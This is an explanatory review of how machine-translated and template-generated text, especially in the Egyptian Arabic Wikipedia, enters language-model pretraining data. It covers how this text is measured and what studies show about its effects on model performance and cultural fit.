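# Machine-translated text in pretraining data: effects on language model performance and cultural alignment

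## What counts as low-quality translated text, and what it might do to a model

Machine-translated text is text that software has translated from one language into another. A good deal of it, much of it from English, ends up in the data used to train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers add some of it deliberately and include some without noticing. This matters most for languages with little writing online, such as Arabic, and researchers disagree about the effects. Translated text may leave a model with clumsy grammar and with more facts about the United States than about the countries where the language is spoken. It may also supply explanations and subjects that are missing from the web in that language.

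### How a model learns, and where the text comes from

A language model predicts the next word in a text by assigning a probability to every possible word. After "the tea was too", it gives "hot" a high probability and "Thursday" a very low one. As Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in *Speech and Language Processing*, developers build large language models just by training them on this task. At each step, the training program compares the model's prediction with the actual next word, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that word slightly more probable. This is repeated over billions or trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). This stage is called pretraining, and the text is the pretraining corpus. The procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true or well written, so a mistranslated sentence changes the model in the same way as a good one.

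Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies web pages and gives the copies away. Its crawler starts from a list of known sites and explores outward, according to Common Crawl's *Turning 30,000 Arabic Domains Into a Better Crawl* (2026), so a language with few sites on the list can easily remain underrepresented. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data have always leaned towards English. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues, 2025) reports that Arabic is the sixth most spoken language in the world but appears on only about 0.6% of pages in the first two crawls of 2025. W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Arabic for websites* (2026) gives the same figure for the share of websites.

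Wikipedia is the other main source of pretraining text. It is free, fairly clean, and available in more than 340 languages. If a language has few other websites, its Wikipedia edition makes up a large share of the corpus in that language.

Arabic text can be correct and still be in the wrong variety of the language. Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) is the formal language that Arabic speakers share for writing, news and speeches. In daily life they speak regional dialects such as Egyptian or Moroccan, which they increasingly write too, sometimes in Latin letters. Wikipedia has a main Arabic edition and separate Egyptian and Moroccan ones, so a page in correct MSA is in the wrong variety if it appears in the Egyptian or Moroccan edition.

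Translated text gets into both sources by accident, when someone publishes a machine translation and the next crawl or Wikipedia download includes it. *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation* (Alshahrani, Haroon and colleagues, 2024) describes how a few registered users of the Egyptian edition of Wikipedia ran simple templates through Google Translate and produced more than a million articles from English without checking them. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* reports that automatic translations have swamped many of the smaller editions.

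Developers also add translations deliberately. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes continued pretraining, or further training of an existing model. Natural Arabic web text and literature made up 19% of the main training mixture and translated and synthetic material 44%, because natural Arabic "runs out long before the token budget". The developers of *Fanar 2.0* (2026), another Arabic system, use their own translation engines to fill gaps in formal and technical Arabic. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) presents a corpus of more than 2.8 trillion tokens for 22 Indian languages, built partly by translating from English. By contrast, the developers behind *State-of-the-Art Arabic Language Modeling with Sparse MoE Fine-Tuning and Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2026) strongly prefer text that people wrote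 in Arabic, and mix it with 20% English.

### Four faults in one short article

People who call translated text "low quality" may mean any of four things. An invented example has all of them. Suppose an Arabic encyclopaedia contains this article, rendered here in English:

> Walter Pell is a jug from the United States. He is from Akron. He played for Toledo. He retired in 1958. He died in 1998.

A translation error makes the translated text state something false or break a rule of grammar. For example, the software described Pell, a baseball pitcher, with the Arabic word for the vessel. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes worse errors, including swapped sources and paragraphs based on completely unrelated material. Developers who deliberately translate training data also encounter errors. In a pilot for *Jais 3*, translations of long mathematical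 derivations were often cut short, and the team reduced mathematics from 31% to about 14% of the tokens it planned to translate.

Training on enough errors should make a model assign a higher probability to wrong facts and wrong word forms. The harm probably depends on whether the errors repeat. Scattered errors compete with correct sentences elsewhere in the corpus, whereas software that translates every baseball pitcher as a jug produces the same false statement thousands of times. The National Library of Wales' *Developing responsible approaches to AI generated content in the Welsh language* reports this kind of repetition. Its proofreader found that AI-written Welsh summaries frequently had "quiet films" for "silent films", and that some errors recurred across all the articles.

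The Pell article is also shallow text, which is short, formulaic and low in information. Of its 25 words in English, only six (the player's first and last names, two towns and two years) would change in an article about the next American player. The other 19 stay the same, so 100,000 such articles would contain 1.9 million words of template. A model soon predicts those words almost perfectly and has little left to learn from them, but they still use up part of a fixed training budget. Shallow text can also be produced without translation, by filling an Arabic template with Arabic data. In the Egyptian Wikipedia, shallow text and translation occur together, and Alshahrani and colleagues found that nearly half of its articles had fewer than 50 words.

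In the string of sentences beginning with "He", a native Arabic writer would usually leave out most of the pronouns, because the form of an Arabic verb already shows who is acting. Keeping them is not a mistake, but the result reads like English in Arabic words. Linguists call such traits translationese. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (Kunz, 2026) traces the term to Martin Gellerstam's 1986 study of Swedish novels translated from English. Professional human translators produce translationese too, and their texts tend to be simpler, more explicit and more conventional than native ones. Machine translation also tends to lose variety in words and word forms. These traits are regular enough that simple classifiers can identify the source language of a translated text. Such classifiers have also beaten professional translators at telling translated text from native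 text, using pronouns among other clues.

Translated text appears to have a less varied vocabulary than native text. In Kunz's 100-megabyte samples of English, native web text contained about 836,000 distinct word forms, while samples translated from 24 other languages contained between 351,000 and 611,000. The underlying websites also covered different subjects, which may explain some of the gap. A model trained on translated text would be expected to see rare words and native turns of phrase less often, predict native prose less well, and write more flatly.

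The last fault is that translated text keeps the topics of its source culture, which even a perfect translation would not fix. Few readers in Cairo, for example, will look up a retired baseball player from Akron. Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026), who translated about 100 billion tokens of English web text into other languages for *MultiSynt/MT*, note that names, places and idioms keep their English frame of reference after translation. A model trained on a lot of such text should learn a skewed set of topics and names. Asked for a story about a family holiday, it might write about Thanksgiving. Alshahrani and colleagues argue that the Egyptian articles could make models' outputs fit Egyptian culture less well, but they did not train a language model to test this.

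A different kind of translated page starts with a good American teacher explaining percentages. The teacher defines a percentage as a number of parts in a hundred, shows that a 15% tip on a 40-dollar bill is 6 dollars, and gives five problems about sales tax with worked answers. Strong translation software puts the lesson into fluent, correct Arabic. The page has no errors and is not shallow. It may have a little translationese, and its dollars, tips and sales tax come from American life, where an Arabic textbook might have used zakat, the Muslim alms payment that is usually 2.5% of savings. Pell's article and this lesson are both "machine-translated text", but there is no reason to expect them to affect a model in the same way.

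### What researchers measure

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and lower is better. Singh (2023), in *Natural Language Processing*, defines it as the Nth root of the inverse probability of the test text:

PP(W) = P(w₁ w₂ … w_N)^(−1/N)

Here N is the number of words and P is the probability the model gives to the whole text. P is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each word based on the words before it. Suppose a model assigns the words of a four-word sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, its inverse is 256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, which is the perplexity. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words at each step. Another model that assigns the same words 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/16 has a perplexity of 8, so it predicts the sentence less well.

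A model's perplexity means little unless we know what text it was tested on. A model trained on a million Pell articles would score very well on another thousand of them but badly on an Egyptian newspaper. Jurafsky and Martin advise testing on the kind of language people will use the model for, which for most Arabic speakers is native Arabic. Perplexities per token are also comparable only between models that share a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Differences between tokenizers can be large. *Jais 3* reports an average of 1.86 tokens per Arabic word for its own tokenizer and 4.17 for another, cl100k.

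Downstream accuracy is the share of answers a model gets right on a downstream task, which tests what the model can do after training. The task may be to answer a school exam question, choose between two endings of a story, or pick the grammatical sentence from a pair. AlOtaibi and colleagues average the scores from ten such tasks for Arabic. Guessing yields 25% on questions with four options, so a score of 34% is only 9 points better than guessing.

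Cultural alignment is how well a model's outputs fit the knowledge, norms and references of the people who speak the language. It includes giving the right rate for zakat, suggesting a suitable gift for a host in Amman, and completing a proverb the way an Egyptian would. There is no formula for it, and Arabic speakers in Morocco and Kuwait differ on many of these points. Test writers can also get them wrong. *Jais 3* describes a question in ArabCulture, a test of Arab cultural knowledge, that had three equally plausible answers but counted only one as correct.

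A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another because they draw on different parts of the corpus. Thousands of translated lessons on percentages should help with arithmetic questions in both Arabic and English, but they will not contain the proverb. A small model trained only on Egyptian newspapers and novels might complete the proverb and fail the arithmetic. The tests can also widen the gap. Many widely used tests in other languages are translated from English, as Idahl and colleagues point out, and these favour a model whose training text also came from English.

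### Comparisons that would separate the faults

The cleanest way to find out what one fault does is to train two models on corpora that differ only in that fault and contain the same number of tokens.

| Fault | Train one model on | Train the other on | Where a difference should appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation errors | Machine translations as the software produced them | The same translations after bilingual editors have corrected only the mistakes | Questions of fact, grammar tests |
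| Shallow text | Short template articles written in Arabic | Full articles written in Arabic on the same subjects | Perplexity on native text, downstream accuracy |
| Translationese | Accurate translations into Arabic | Native Arabic texts with the same content | Perplexity on native text, grammar tests, fluency of the model's own writing |
| Content for another culture's readers | Native Arabic articles on American subjects | Native Arabic articles on local subjects, equally long and well written | Tests of cultural alignment |

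Translationese is the hardest to isolate because native and translated texts rarely have the same content. One could translate native Arabic into English and back, which would keep the subject and change the style, but this would also introduce errors that someone would have to remove.

The models being compared must also be trained the same way. The work on filters by AlOtaibi and colleagues is a useful example. Every model had the same design, with 1.23 billion parameters, and trained on about 25 billion tokens under identical settings. Ideally, researchers would also train each model several times from different random starting points, because a gap of half a percentage point between two single runs may be due to chance. They seldom do this in large experiments because of the cost.

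Few real studies separate the faults as cleanly as the table does. The Egyptian Wikipedia differs from the main Arabic one in all four faults at once, and in dialect as well. Comparing translated English lessons with ordinary Arabic web pages gives the translated text an advantage, because the English was better material to begin with. Idahl and colleagues say that any gain from their own translated corpus could come entirely from the quality of the English source.

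When the size of the training set is fixed, adding translated text means including less native text. A developer who has already used all the good native Arabic available chooses instead between adding translations, repeating the native text, and stopping. Translations could be worth adding in that case even if they are worse than the same amount of new native text. *Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that researchers have translated very different material and mixed it with natural text in different ways, which makes general conclusions hard to draw.

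## How much web and Wikipedia text is machine-translated

Machine-translated web pages are rarely labeled, so nobody has a direct count of them. Researchers look for indirect signs, such as the same sentence appearing in a dozen languages. Wikipedia is easier to check because it keeps a public record of who created each article and when.

### Sentences that exist in many languages

*A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal et al., 2024) starts from ccMatrix, a collection of 10.9 billion sentence pairs that appear to be translations of each other. The builders of ccMatrix used a program called LASER to turn each sentence from 32 Common Crawl snapshots into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then paired sentences in different languages whose numbers were close.

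Thompson and colleagues merged these pairs into larger sets. For example, if English "hello" is paired with both Spanish "hola" and Portuguese "olá", all three go into one set. Their program worked through the pairs from the closest match to the loosest. It started a new set if neither sentence was already in one, and if one was, it added the other to that set. The team then removed near-duplicates, which left 6.4 billion unique sentences in 90 languages, grouped into 2.2 billion sets.

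Of these sentences, 57.1% were multi-way parallel, meaning they belonged to sets of translations in three or more languages. The collection includes only sentences that have a translation, so this figure is not the share of the web that is machine-translated. Only 9.4% of the unique English sentences and 17.5% of the unique French sentences in the crawls had a translation in another language. These shares include originals as well as translations, since the method doesn't show which sentence came first.

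Languages with little text online tended to be in larger sets. Sets averaged 8.6 languages for the ten languages with the least text in ccMatrix and 4.0 for the ten with the most. Few people would pay human translators to put an ordinary web page into eight languages, so the larger sets suggest machine translation.

The stronger evidence is the quality of the translations. The team used CometQE, a model that predicts how human judges would rate a translation, to score a million sentence pairs in each of eight directions, such as English to German. The average score was 6.2 points lower in the largest sets than in the smallest, and it fell for both short and long sentences.

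| Languages in the set | Share of all sentences | Average CometQE score | Length of English sentences (characters) | English sentences classed as conversation and opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.9% | 74.5 | 103.7 | 22.5% |
| 3–4 | 29.7% | 72.7 | 86.0 | 29.9% |
| 5–7 | 15.7% | 70.4 | 71.2 | 33.3% |
| 8 or more | 11.7% | 68.3 | 59.9 | 40.1% |

As the table shows, English sentences in the larger sets were also shorter. They were easier to predict, with lower perplexity under GPT-2, an early language model. Professional linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences into 20 topics. "Conversation and opinion" rose from 22.5% of sentences available in two languages to 40.1% of those available in eight or more, while business and finance fell from 10.6% to 6.6%.

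The team searched the web for 100 of the conversation and opinion sentences from the larger sets to find out where they came from. Most came from articles that took little or no expertise to write, such as six tips for new boat owners or advice on deciding to be happy. The English showed no signs of translation. The team concluded that someone had probably produced the articles cheaply in English to earn advertising money, then used software to publish them in many other languages. If so, much of this text was already shallow in English, and translation added errors.

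The study does not identify individual sentences as machine-translated. It infers machine translation from low quality scores, and all eight translation directions it scored were between large languages (English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese). Thompson and colleagues' most worrying conclusion, however, is that machine translation makes up a large fraction of all web text in small languages. They could calculate the share of sentences with a translation only for the 54 languages with the most text, so their conclusion is an extrapolation for the other 36.

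Some of the method's biases would inflate the estimate of machine-translated text. Common Crawl discovers new pages by following links, and pages often link to their own translations. LASER also scores machine translations as closer to the original than human ones, by about 2.8% on average, so ccMatrix may contain more machine translation than the web does. Human translators also translate some texts into many languages. The share of sentences about religion rose from 3.4% in the smallest sets to 5.4% in the largest, perhaps because of scripture.

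The inference has some independent support. Website owners can install plug-ins that translate their pages automatically, and the developers of ParaCrawl, another collection of translated web text, use simple rules to remove the output of common ones. They told the team that these rules remove most of the sentence pairs they have collected in small languages that popular translation software supports.

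The findings also rest on old snapshots, dating from December 2017 to February 2020, before ChatGPT and much of the recent improvement in translation software. Web text translated today should contain fewer errors, but it's also cheaper and easier to produce.

### Newer crawls

HPLT, a project that builds multilingual corpora from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive, provides some evidence from later crawls. Its researchers had speakers of each language read sampled documents and mark the unnatural ones. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) reports that the speakers marked 9% of the Arabic documents (confidence interval 5% to 13%), 13% of the English, 25% of the Chinese and 0% of the Bengali.

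The project's next release, *HPLT 3.0* (2025), defines "unnatural" text broadly, including lists of keywords for search engines and pages full of boilerplate as well as "very obvious machine translation". If the earlier readers used the same definition, obvious machine translation made up at most 9% of the Arabic sample. They would not have noticed fluent machine translation. The judgments are also subjective. In *HPLT 3.0*, one Czech reader marked 34% of texts as unnatural and another marked 1%.

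In the earlier HPLT release, a document from the newer Common Crawl snapshots was about half as likely to be unnatural as one from the older snapshots. This could be because the web contains less machine translation than it used to, or because translation software has improved so much that readers no longer notice its output, but the samples don't show which.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, measured a related quantity, the share of pages containing text that a language model wrote or edited. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, ran them through AI detectors, and corrected for the detectors' errors. The share rose from near zero before 2022 to about 24% in August 2026. It was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English.

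These figures don't show how much of the web is machine-translated. The study counts pages that chatbots translated together with pages they wrote from scratch, and it isn't designed to detect the output of older translation software. It also groups all non-English languages together, so it gives no figure for Arabic. The findings still matter to anyone translating English web pages into Arabic for training, because unless they filter the pages first, a growing share of the English source text will be model-generated.

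### The Egyptian Wikipedia

The best-documented case of mass translation is the Egyptian Arabic edition of Wikipedia. Alshahrani, Wali and Matthews (2022), in *Learning From Arabic Corpora But Not Always From Arabic Speakers*, found that this edition grew from about 20,000 articles in mid-2019 to nearly 1.6 million in mid-2022. It had only 190 active users at the time, compared with 4,820 for the main Arabic edition, which had taken 19 years to reach 1.2 million articles. In June 2020 alone, the Egyptian edition gained about 253,000 articles, more than ten times as many as the English edition.

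Maher Baker, one of the most active contributors, described the process in the book *How I Wrote a Million Wikipedia Articles*. Baker first searched Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia, for items of the same kind, such as football players. A script put each player's name, date of birth, citizenship and birthplace into a fixed English sentence. Google Translate turned the sentence into MSA, and another program published it.

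Baker didn't explain how the MSA text was converted into Egyptian Arabic, and Alshahrani and colleagues suspect that much of it was left in MSA. They cite the Egyptian edition's article on the Nabq Protected Area, which is mostly in MSA.

The 2022 audit and a second one from 2024 give three different figures that readers could take for the share of translated articles:

| Figure | Date of the data | What it counts |
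|---|---|---|
| 63% | July 2022 | Articles that one account created |
| 95.56% | March 2024 | Articles that two accounts created, including 88.57% from the account in the 2022 audit |
| 42.72% | Not given (2024 audit) | Articles described as template-translated, with no calculation |

The 2022 figure of 63% was probably too low. The 2024 audit found 88.57% for the same account, and new articles can't explain the increase because the whole edition grew by only about 25,000 articles between the two audits. The 2022 figure corresponds to "over 1 million" articles, while the 2024 audit used a different statistics service and counted 1,436,430.

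The 42.72% figure is hard to accept because it would mean about 693,000 articles, while the same paper reports more than a million template-translated articles, at least 62% of the edition. The 95.56% figure is the share of articles created by the two accounts, by whatever method. It equals the translated share only if those accounts used templates for every article and nobody else used them. The true share is probably between 62% and about 96%.

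In the 2024 audit, articles averaged 100 words in the Egyptian edition, 170 in the Moroccan and 300 in the main Arabic edition. These averages exclude articles with fewer than 50 words, which the text-extraction software discards, so the true Egyptian average must be lower.

Alshahrani and colleagues misstate how many Egyptian articles the software discarded. They write that it discarded nearly 741,000, or 46%. But their table shows that 736,158 of 1,621,745 articles remained, so the software discarded 885,587, or about 55%, for having fewer than 50 words. They most likely confused the articles they kept, about 45%, with the ones they lost. For the other two editions, the text and the table agree.

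After this step, the Egyptian edition had 74 million words and the main Arabic edition had 265 million, even though the Egyptian edition has about a third more articles. The number of articles is therefore a poor guide to how much text an edition would add to a corpus.

#### Variety of words

The simplest measure of lexical diversity, or variety of vocabulary, is the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. The ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words repeat. The Egyptian and main Arabic editions both have a ratio of 0.010, although the main edition has more than three times as many words. Dividing by the square root of the total doesn't solve this problem. It gives almost the same score to the Egyptian edition (88.12) and the Moroccan one (88.27), which is 64 times smaller.

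Alshahrani and colleagues therefore used the Measure of Textual Lexical Diversity (MTLD), which reduces the effect of length. A program reads the text word by word and recalculates the type-token ratio after each one. When the ratio drops below a threshold, here 0.72, the program marks the end of a stretch and starts again from the next word. The score is the average length of a stretch:

MTLD = total number of words / number of stretches

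An unfinished stretch at the end counts as a fraction. The program usually reads the text forwards and backwards and averages the two results.

The invented article about the baseball player Walter Pell illustrates this. It has 25 words in English, 19 of them different, so the ratio at the end is 0.76. Suppose the next article follows the same template and begins "John Smith is a jug". The two new names raise the ratio slightly, but "is", "a" and "jug" are repeats and lower it to 21/30, or 0.70, so the first stretch ends after 30 words. A more varied text would continue for much longer before reaching the threshold.

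The Egyptian Wikipedia edition scored 45.69, the main Arabic edition 71.20 and the Moroccan edition 89.77. The score is the average number of words before the vocabulary becomes repetitive.

The low Egyptian score is consistent with the use of templates, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of translation, because bots also created much of the main Arabic edition. The high Moroccan score may be partly due to spelling. Moroccan Arabic has no written standard, so the same word can be spelled several ways, and each spelling counts as a different word.

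#### Repeated phrases

The audit also looked for phrases that recur unusually often. For every n from 1 to 50, the researchers found the most common n-gram (a sequence of n words) in each edition and counted how often it occurred. In ordinary writing, the count falls quickly as n increases. Thousands of articles may contain "he was born in", but few will share the same ten words in a row. If authors are filling in a template, the count hardly falls until n is longer than the fixed part of the template.

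In the main Arabic edition, the most common 5-gram appeared 141,880 times and the most common 10-gram 38,790 times. In the Egyptian edition, the counts were 222,964 and 222,935. The repeated phrases come from astronomy, including one that describes the galaxy as part of the celestial sphere and another that defines right ascension, a coordinate for locating stars. If each phrase appears once per article, about 30% of the Egyptian articles with at least 50 words contain the same passage.

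The test detects templated text, whether or not it was translated. In the main Arabic edition, the most common 10-gram comes from a census template about the number of families in a town. In the Moroccan edition, many of the top phrases are formatting code left over from text extraction, such as "width text textcolor black fontsize". The Egyptian result is strong evidence of translation only because Baker has described how the templates worked.

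### Other Wikipedias

Wikipedia labels articles that registered bots create, so developers can filter them out of a dataset. Bots created 99.61% of the articles in the Cebuano edition. Articles that ordinary accounts create by template translation have no such label. *Performance Implications of Using Unrepresentative Corpora in Arabic Natural Language Processing* (Alshahrani et al., 2023) reports that Wikipedia's records attribute only 15 of the 1,616,530 articles in the Egyptian Arabic edition to bots, compared with 40% of those in the main Arabic edition. A developer who removed every labelled bot article would lose a large part of the main edition, which is the better of the two, and keep almost all of the Egyptian one.

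One alternative is to look at how much people work together on an edition. Wikipedia's own measure, called depth, is:

Depth = (edits / articles) × (non-articles / articles) × (1 − articles / total pages)

Non-articles include discussion pages and user pages, where editors talk to each other. The formula can give very high scores to tiny editions because it divides by the number of articles twice. In 2023 the Greenlandic edition, with 242 articles, scored 2,306, compared with 1,178 for the English edition.

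Alshahrani, Alshahrani and Matthews (2023), in *DEPTH+*, proposed a revised version that leaves out bot-created articles and bot edits, and takes account of the number of people involved:

DEPTH+ = administrators × (active users / registered users) × (edits / total pages) × (non-articles / articles)

English then scores 377 and Greenlandic 0.70. The formula gives about 2.3 for the main Arabic edition, 0.41 for the Moroccan and 0.007 for the Egyptian, using July 2022 counts that include bot activity. The Egyptian score is so low partly because hardly anyone was discussing what to write, and four fifths of the edition's pages are articles, compared with about a fifth or less in the other two.

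A very low DEPTH+ score is therefore a useful warning, but it applies to a whole edition and doesn't identify which articles to remove. It also doesn't show whether a lack of editors is due to translation or something else. Alshahrani and colleagues acknowledge that DEPTH+ doesn't solve the problem of translated articles, and that the only way to count them is to examine each edition separately.

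Other small editions appear to have similar problems. In 2025, volunteers who work on Wikipedia in four African languages estimated, in interviews with MIT Technology Review, that between 40% and 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations.

*Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (Chen, 2026) compares how 20 Wikipedia editions describe 150 concepts, such as DNA, democracy and censorship. In a small check of 889 articles, 13.3% came from bots or translation, but the share was 41.5% in Swahili. The Swahili figure may not match the share of machine translation in that edition as a whole, because it combines bots with translation and covers only prominent concepts.

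Some editors have responded by deleting articles. MIT Technology Review reports that Kenneth Wehr, who took over the Greenlandic Wikipedia around 2021, began by removing almost everything in it because he believed the edition couldn't survive otherwise. Deletion keeps the articles out of future Wikipedia downloads but doesn't remove them from corpora developers have already built.

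## Models trained on the three Arabic Wikipedias

Mass translation from English dominates the Egyptian edition of Wikipedia, but not the main Arabic or Moroccan editions. In 2023, Alshahrani and colleagues trained the same kinds of model on each edition and tested them on basic facts about Arab countries. Models trained on the main edition, which is in MSA, did much better than models trained on the Egyptian one, and the team attributed the gap to template translation. But the editions also differ in size, dialect and subject matter, and the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of these differences from the effect of translation.

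### The models and the tests

The team downloaded the three editions as they stood on 1 January 2023 and trained two kinds of model on each. The first kind, a word embedding, represents each word as a vector, which here is a list of 300 numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. The team trained five embeddings per edition with methods from the 2010s: two versions each of Word2Vec and fastText, and one of GloVe.

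The second kind was a masked language model, which learns to predict hidden words from the text on both sides. The team used the RoBERTa architecture with half the usual number of layers, which left 83 million parameters. Each edition had its own tokenizer with a vocabulary of 52,000 tokens.

The embeddings were tested on the Arab States Analogy Dataset (ASAD), which covers the capitals, currencies, nationalities and continents of 20 Arab states. Pairing each state with each of the other 19 gives 380 analogies for each kind of fact, or 1,520 in total. One example is "Cairo is to Egypt as Rabat is to what?" To answer it, the program subtracts the vector for Cairo from the vector for Egypt, which gives roughly the step from a capital to its country, and adds the result to the vector for Rabat. The sum should be close to the vector for Morocco.

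Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, with Cairo at (2, 1), Egypt at (2, 4) and Rabat at (5, 1). Then:

Rabat − Cairo + Egypt = (5 − 2 + 2, 1 − 1 + 4) = (5, 4)

The program looks for the word whose vector points most nearly in the direction of (5, 4). It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If Morocco is at (6, 5) and Tunisia at (3, 4), their similarities to (5, 4) are 0.9998 and 0.97, so the program correctly answers "Morocco".

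Two problems with Arabic names affect the test for all three editions. Algeria, Djibouti, Kuwait and Tunisia each share a name with their capital in Arabic, so when one of them is the example, the subtraction gives zero. This happens in 76 of the 380 capital analogies. The team also removed the marks that distinguish Oman from Amman, the capital of Jordan, so the two places share one vector.

The team tested the masked models on the Masked Arab States Dataset (MASD), which has 160 sentences with a missing word, 40 for each kind of fact. One sentence is "The currency of Egypt is the ____", and the answer is "pound". They had first tried "The pound is the currency of ____", but Sudan, Lebanon and Syria would also be correct answers.

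For each sentence, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the main score counts an answer as correct if it is among the ten most probable. If a model's list for Egypt begins "dinar, dollar, pound", the answer counts as correct even though the first choice is wrong. This scoring is lenient because Arab states use only a few currencies and lie on two continents. A model could get many of these prompts right by filling its top ten with currency names.

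### The scores

This table gives the share of analogies for which each embedding's top-ranked answer was correct. Word2Vec and fastText each have two versions, CBOW and skip-gram.

| Method | Main edition (MSA) | Egyptian | Moroccan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec, CBOW | 53.88% | 13.88% | 1.91% |
| Word2Vec, skip-gram | 53.82% | 5.00% | 2.11% |
| fastText, CBOW | 21.97% | 10.13% | 1.71% |
| fastText, skip-gram | 39.67% | 11.64% | 3.68% |
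| GloVe | 36.58% | 0.53% | 0.13% |

The masked models' scores follow the same order. The table shows the number of correct prompts out of 160.

| Edition | Answer in top 10 | Answer in top 50 | Answer in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main (MSA) | 69 (43.12%) | 72 (45.00%) | 81 (50.62%) |
| Egyptian | 13 (8.12%) | 41 (25.62%) | 56 (35.00%) |
| Moroccan | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 1 (0.62%) |

Models trained on the Egyptian edition outperformed those trained on the Moroccan one with every method, although the team considers the Moroccan edition much more representative of its speakers. The obvious reason is that the Moroccan edition had only about 720,000 words. The team therefore concluded that a good corpus must be both large and "organic", meaning written by native speakers.

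However, the Moroccan model's 0% is not informative about Moroccan text, because the model had barely started to learn. Alshahrani published a description of each masked model with its training log: *Arabic Wikipedia (arRoBERTaBASE)* (2023), *Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia (arzRoBERTaBASE)* (2023) and *Moroccan Arabic Wikipedia (aryRoBERTaBASE)* (2023). The Moroccan model was trained for fewer than 200 steps, compared with more than 12,000 for each of the other two. Any text of that length would probably have produced the same score, so only the main and Egyptian editions can be usefully compared.

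### Size

The main edition had 258.7 million words, nearly four times the Egyptian edition's 65.6 million. A larger corpus provides more examples of each word for training an embedding, so the size difference probably explains some of the gap in the analogy scores.

A rough calculation suggests that size doesn't explain most of the 40-point gap between the main and Egyptian editions. The Egyptian edition has 91 times as many words as the Moroccan one, and its Word2Vec CBOW score is 12 points higher, or about 6 points for each tenfold increase in text. At that rate, the main edition's extra text would add only 3 or 4 points. The rate may not be constant, though, because scores can stay low until a model has enough text and then rise quickly. Retraining on 65.6 million words of the main edition would have tested this, but the team reports no such run.

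The masked models' training data differed in size much less than the word counts suggest. The team describes its training units as sentences, but they average 90 words in the Egyptian edition and 238 in the main one, so they are probably whole articles. The computation recorded in the logs works out to 128 tokens per unit, so the training program apparently cut off each article after 128 tokens and padded the shorter ones. If so, the MSA model saw at most 108 million tokens per pass through its corpus, and the Egyptian model at most 93 million. This 16% difference can't account for the gap between 69 correct prompts and 13.

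### Dialect and wording

The problem for the masked models is instead that all the prompts are in MSA. The team chose facts about countries because these are the same in every dialect, but the words and spellings around them differ.

Word counts from Wikilangs, a project that trains small models on Wikipedia editions, show how common the differences are. The prompts spell the word for "in" as في. Wikilangs' *Egyptian Arabic* lists the same preposition with a dotless last letter, فى, as the edition's most common word, with 4.4 million occurrences. The prompts also use هي for "is", while هيا appears more than a million times in the Egyptian edition. A tokenizer treats the two spellings as different strings, though a reader hardly notices the difference. The Egyptian model therefore had to complete sentences built partly from words it had rarely seen.

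The team's scoring program accepts several spellings of an answer, including the dotless letter, but this doesn't help a model process the prompt. The program also doesn't account for larger differences. For example, the sample text in Wikilangs' *Moroccan Arabic* (2025) spells Morocco as لمغريب, but the expected answer is المغرب. A model trained on the Moroccan edition would get no credit for using that edition's name for the country.

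The Egyptian model's scores with more guesses fit this explanation. With 100 guesses instead of 10, the Egyptian model answered 43 more prompts correctly, and the MSA model only 12 more. Alshahrani and colleagues infer that the Egyptian model has only a weak link between the prompts and their answers. That could be because it learned little about Arab countries, or because the prompts were in a variety of Arabic that it had rarely seen. Rewriting the 160 prompts in Egyptian Arabic would help distinguish between these two causes.

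Wording matters less for the analogies than for the prompts, since the analogies consist of single words, mostly proper names. Size could distort the analogy results, and dialect could distort the prompt results, but the Egyptian edition did badly on both tests, so neither factor is likely to fully explain its poor results.

### Subject matter and repetition

Even so, the results don't show that translation is to blame. The Egyptian edition has hundreds of thousands of articles about stars, galaxies and foreign footballers. Few of them would mention Rabat or the Moroccan dirham even if Egyptians had written them all. Both tests cover only Arab states, so a corpus on other subjects is at a disadvantage, whatever language it was first written in.

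The training logs provide better evidence of harm from repetition. They record the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the hidden words in its own training text. In the last part of training, the loss was 0.57 for the Egyptian model and 2.89 for the MSA model, equivalent to perplexities of about 1.8 and 18. One would expect shallow text to produce a loss as low as the Egyptian model's, whether or not the text was machine-translated.

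The team also calculated pseudo-perplexity, a version of perplexity for masked models computed by hiding each token in turn. The MSA model scored 23.70, the Egyptian 115.80 and the Moroccan 5,379.89. Alshahrani and colleagues read the Egyptian score as a sign of damage from template translation, but the scores aren't comparable because each model had its own tokenizer and was tested on different text. Each test used 500 passages from the edition the model was trained on. Those passages were probably also in the training data, since the model descriptions mention no text held back for testing.

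The Egyptian score is also hard to reconcile with the log, because a model with a perplexity of about 1.8 on its training text should not score 115.80 on passages from the same edition. The paper doesn't discuss the discrepancy. Perhaps the sample, which the team limited to passages of 400 to 500 characters, contained fewer templates than the edition as a whole.

### The main edition with and without bot articles

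A second experiment avoids the problems of dialect and wording. The team removed the bot-written articles, which made up 40% of the main edition, then retrained the models and repeated the tests. The masked model's score with ten guesses rose from 43.12% to 45.62%. The team presents this as evidence that automatically generated articles do harm.
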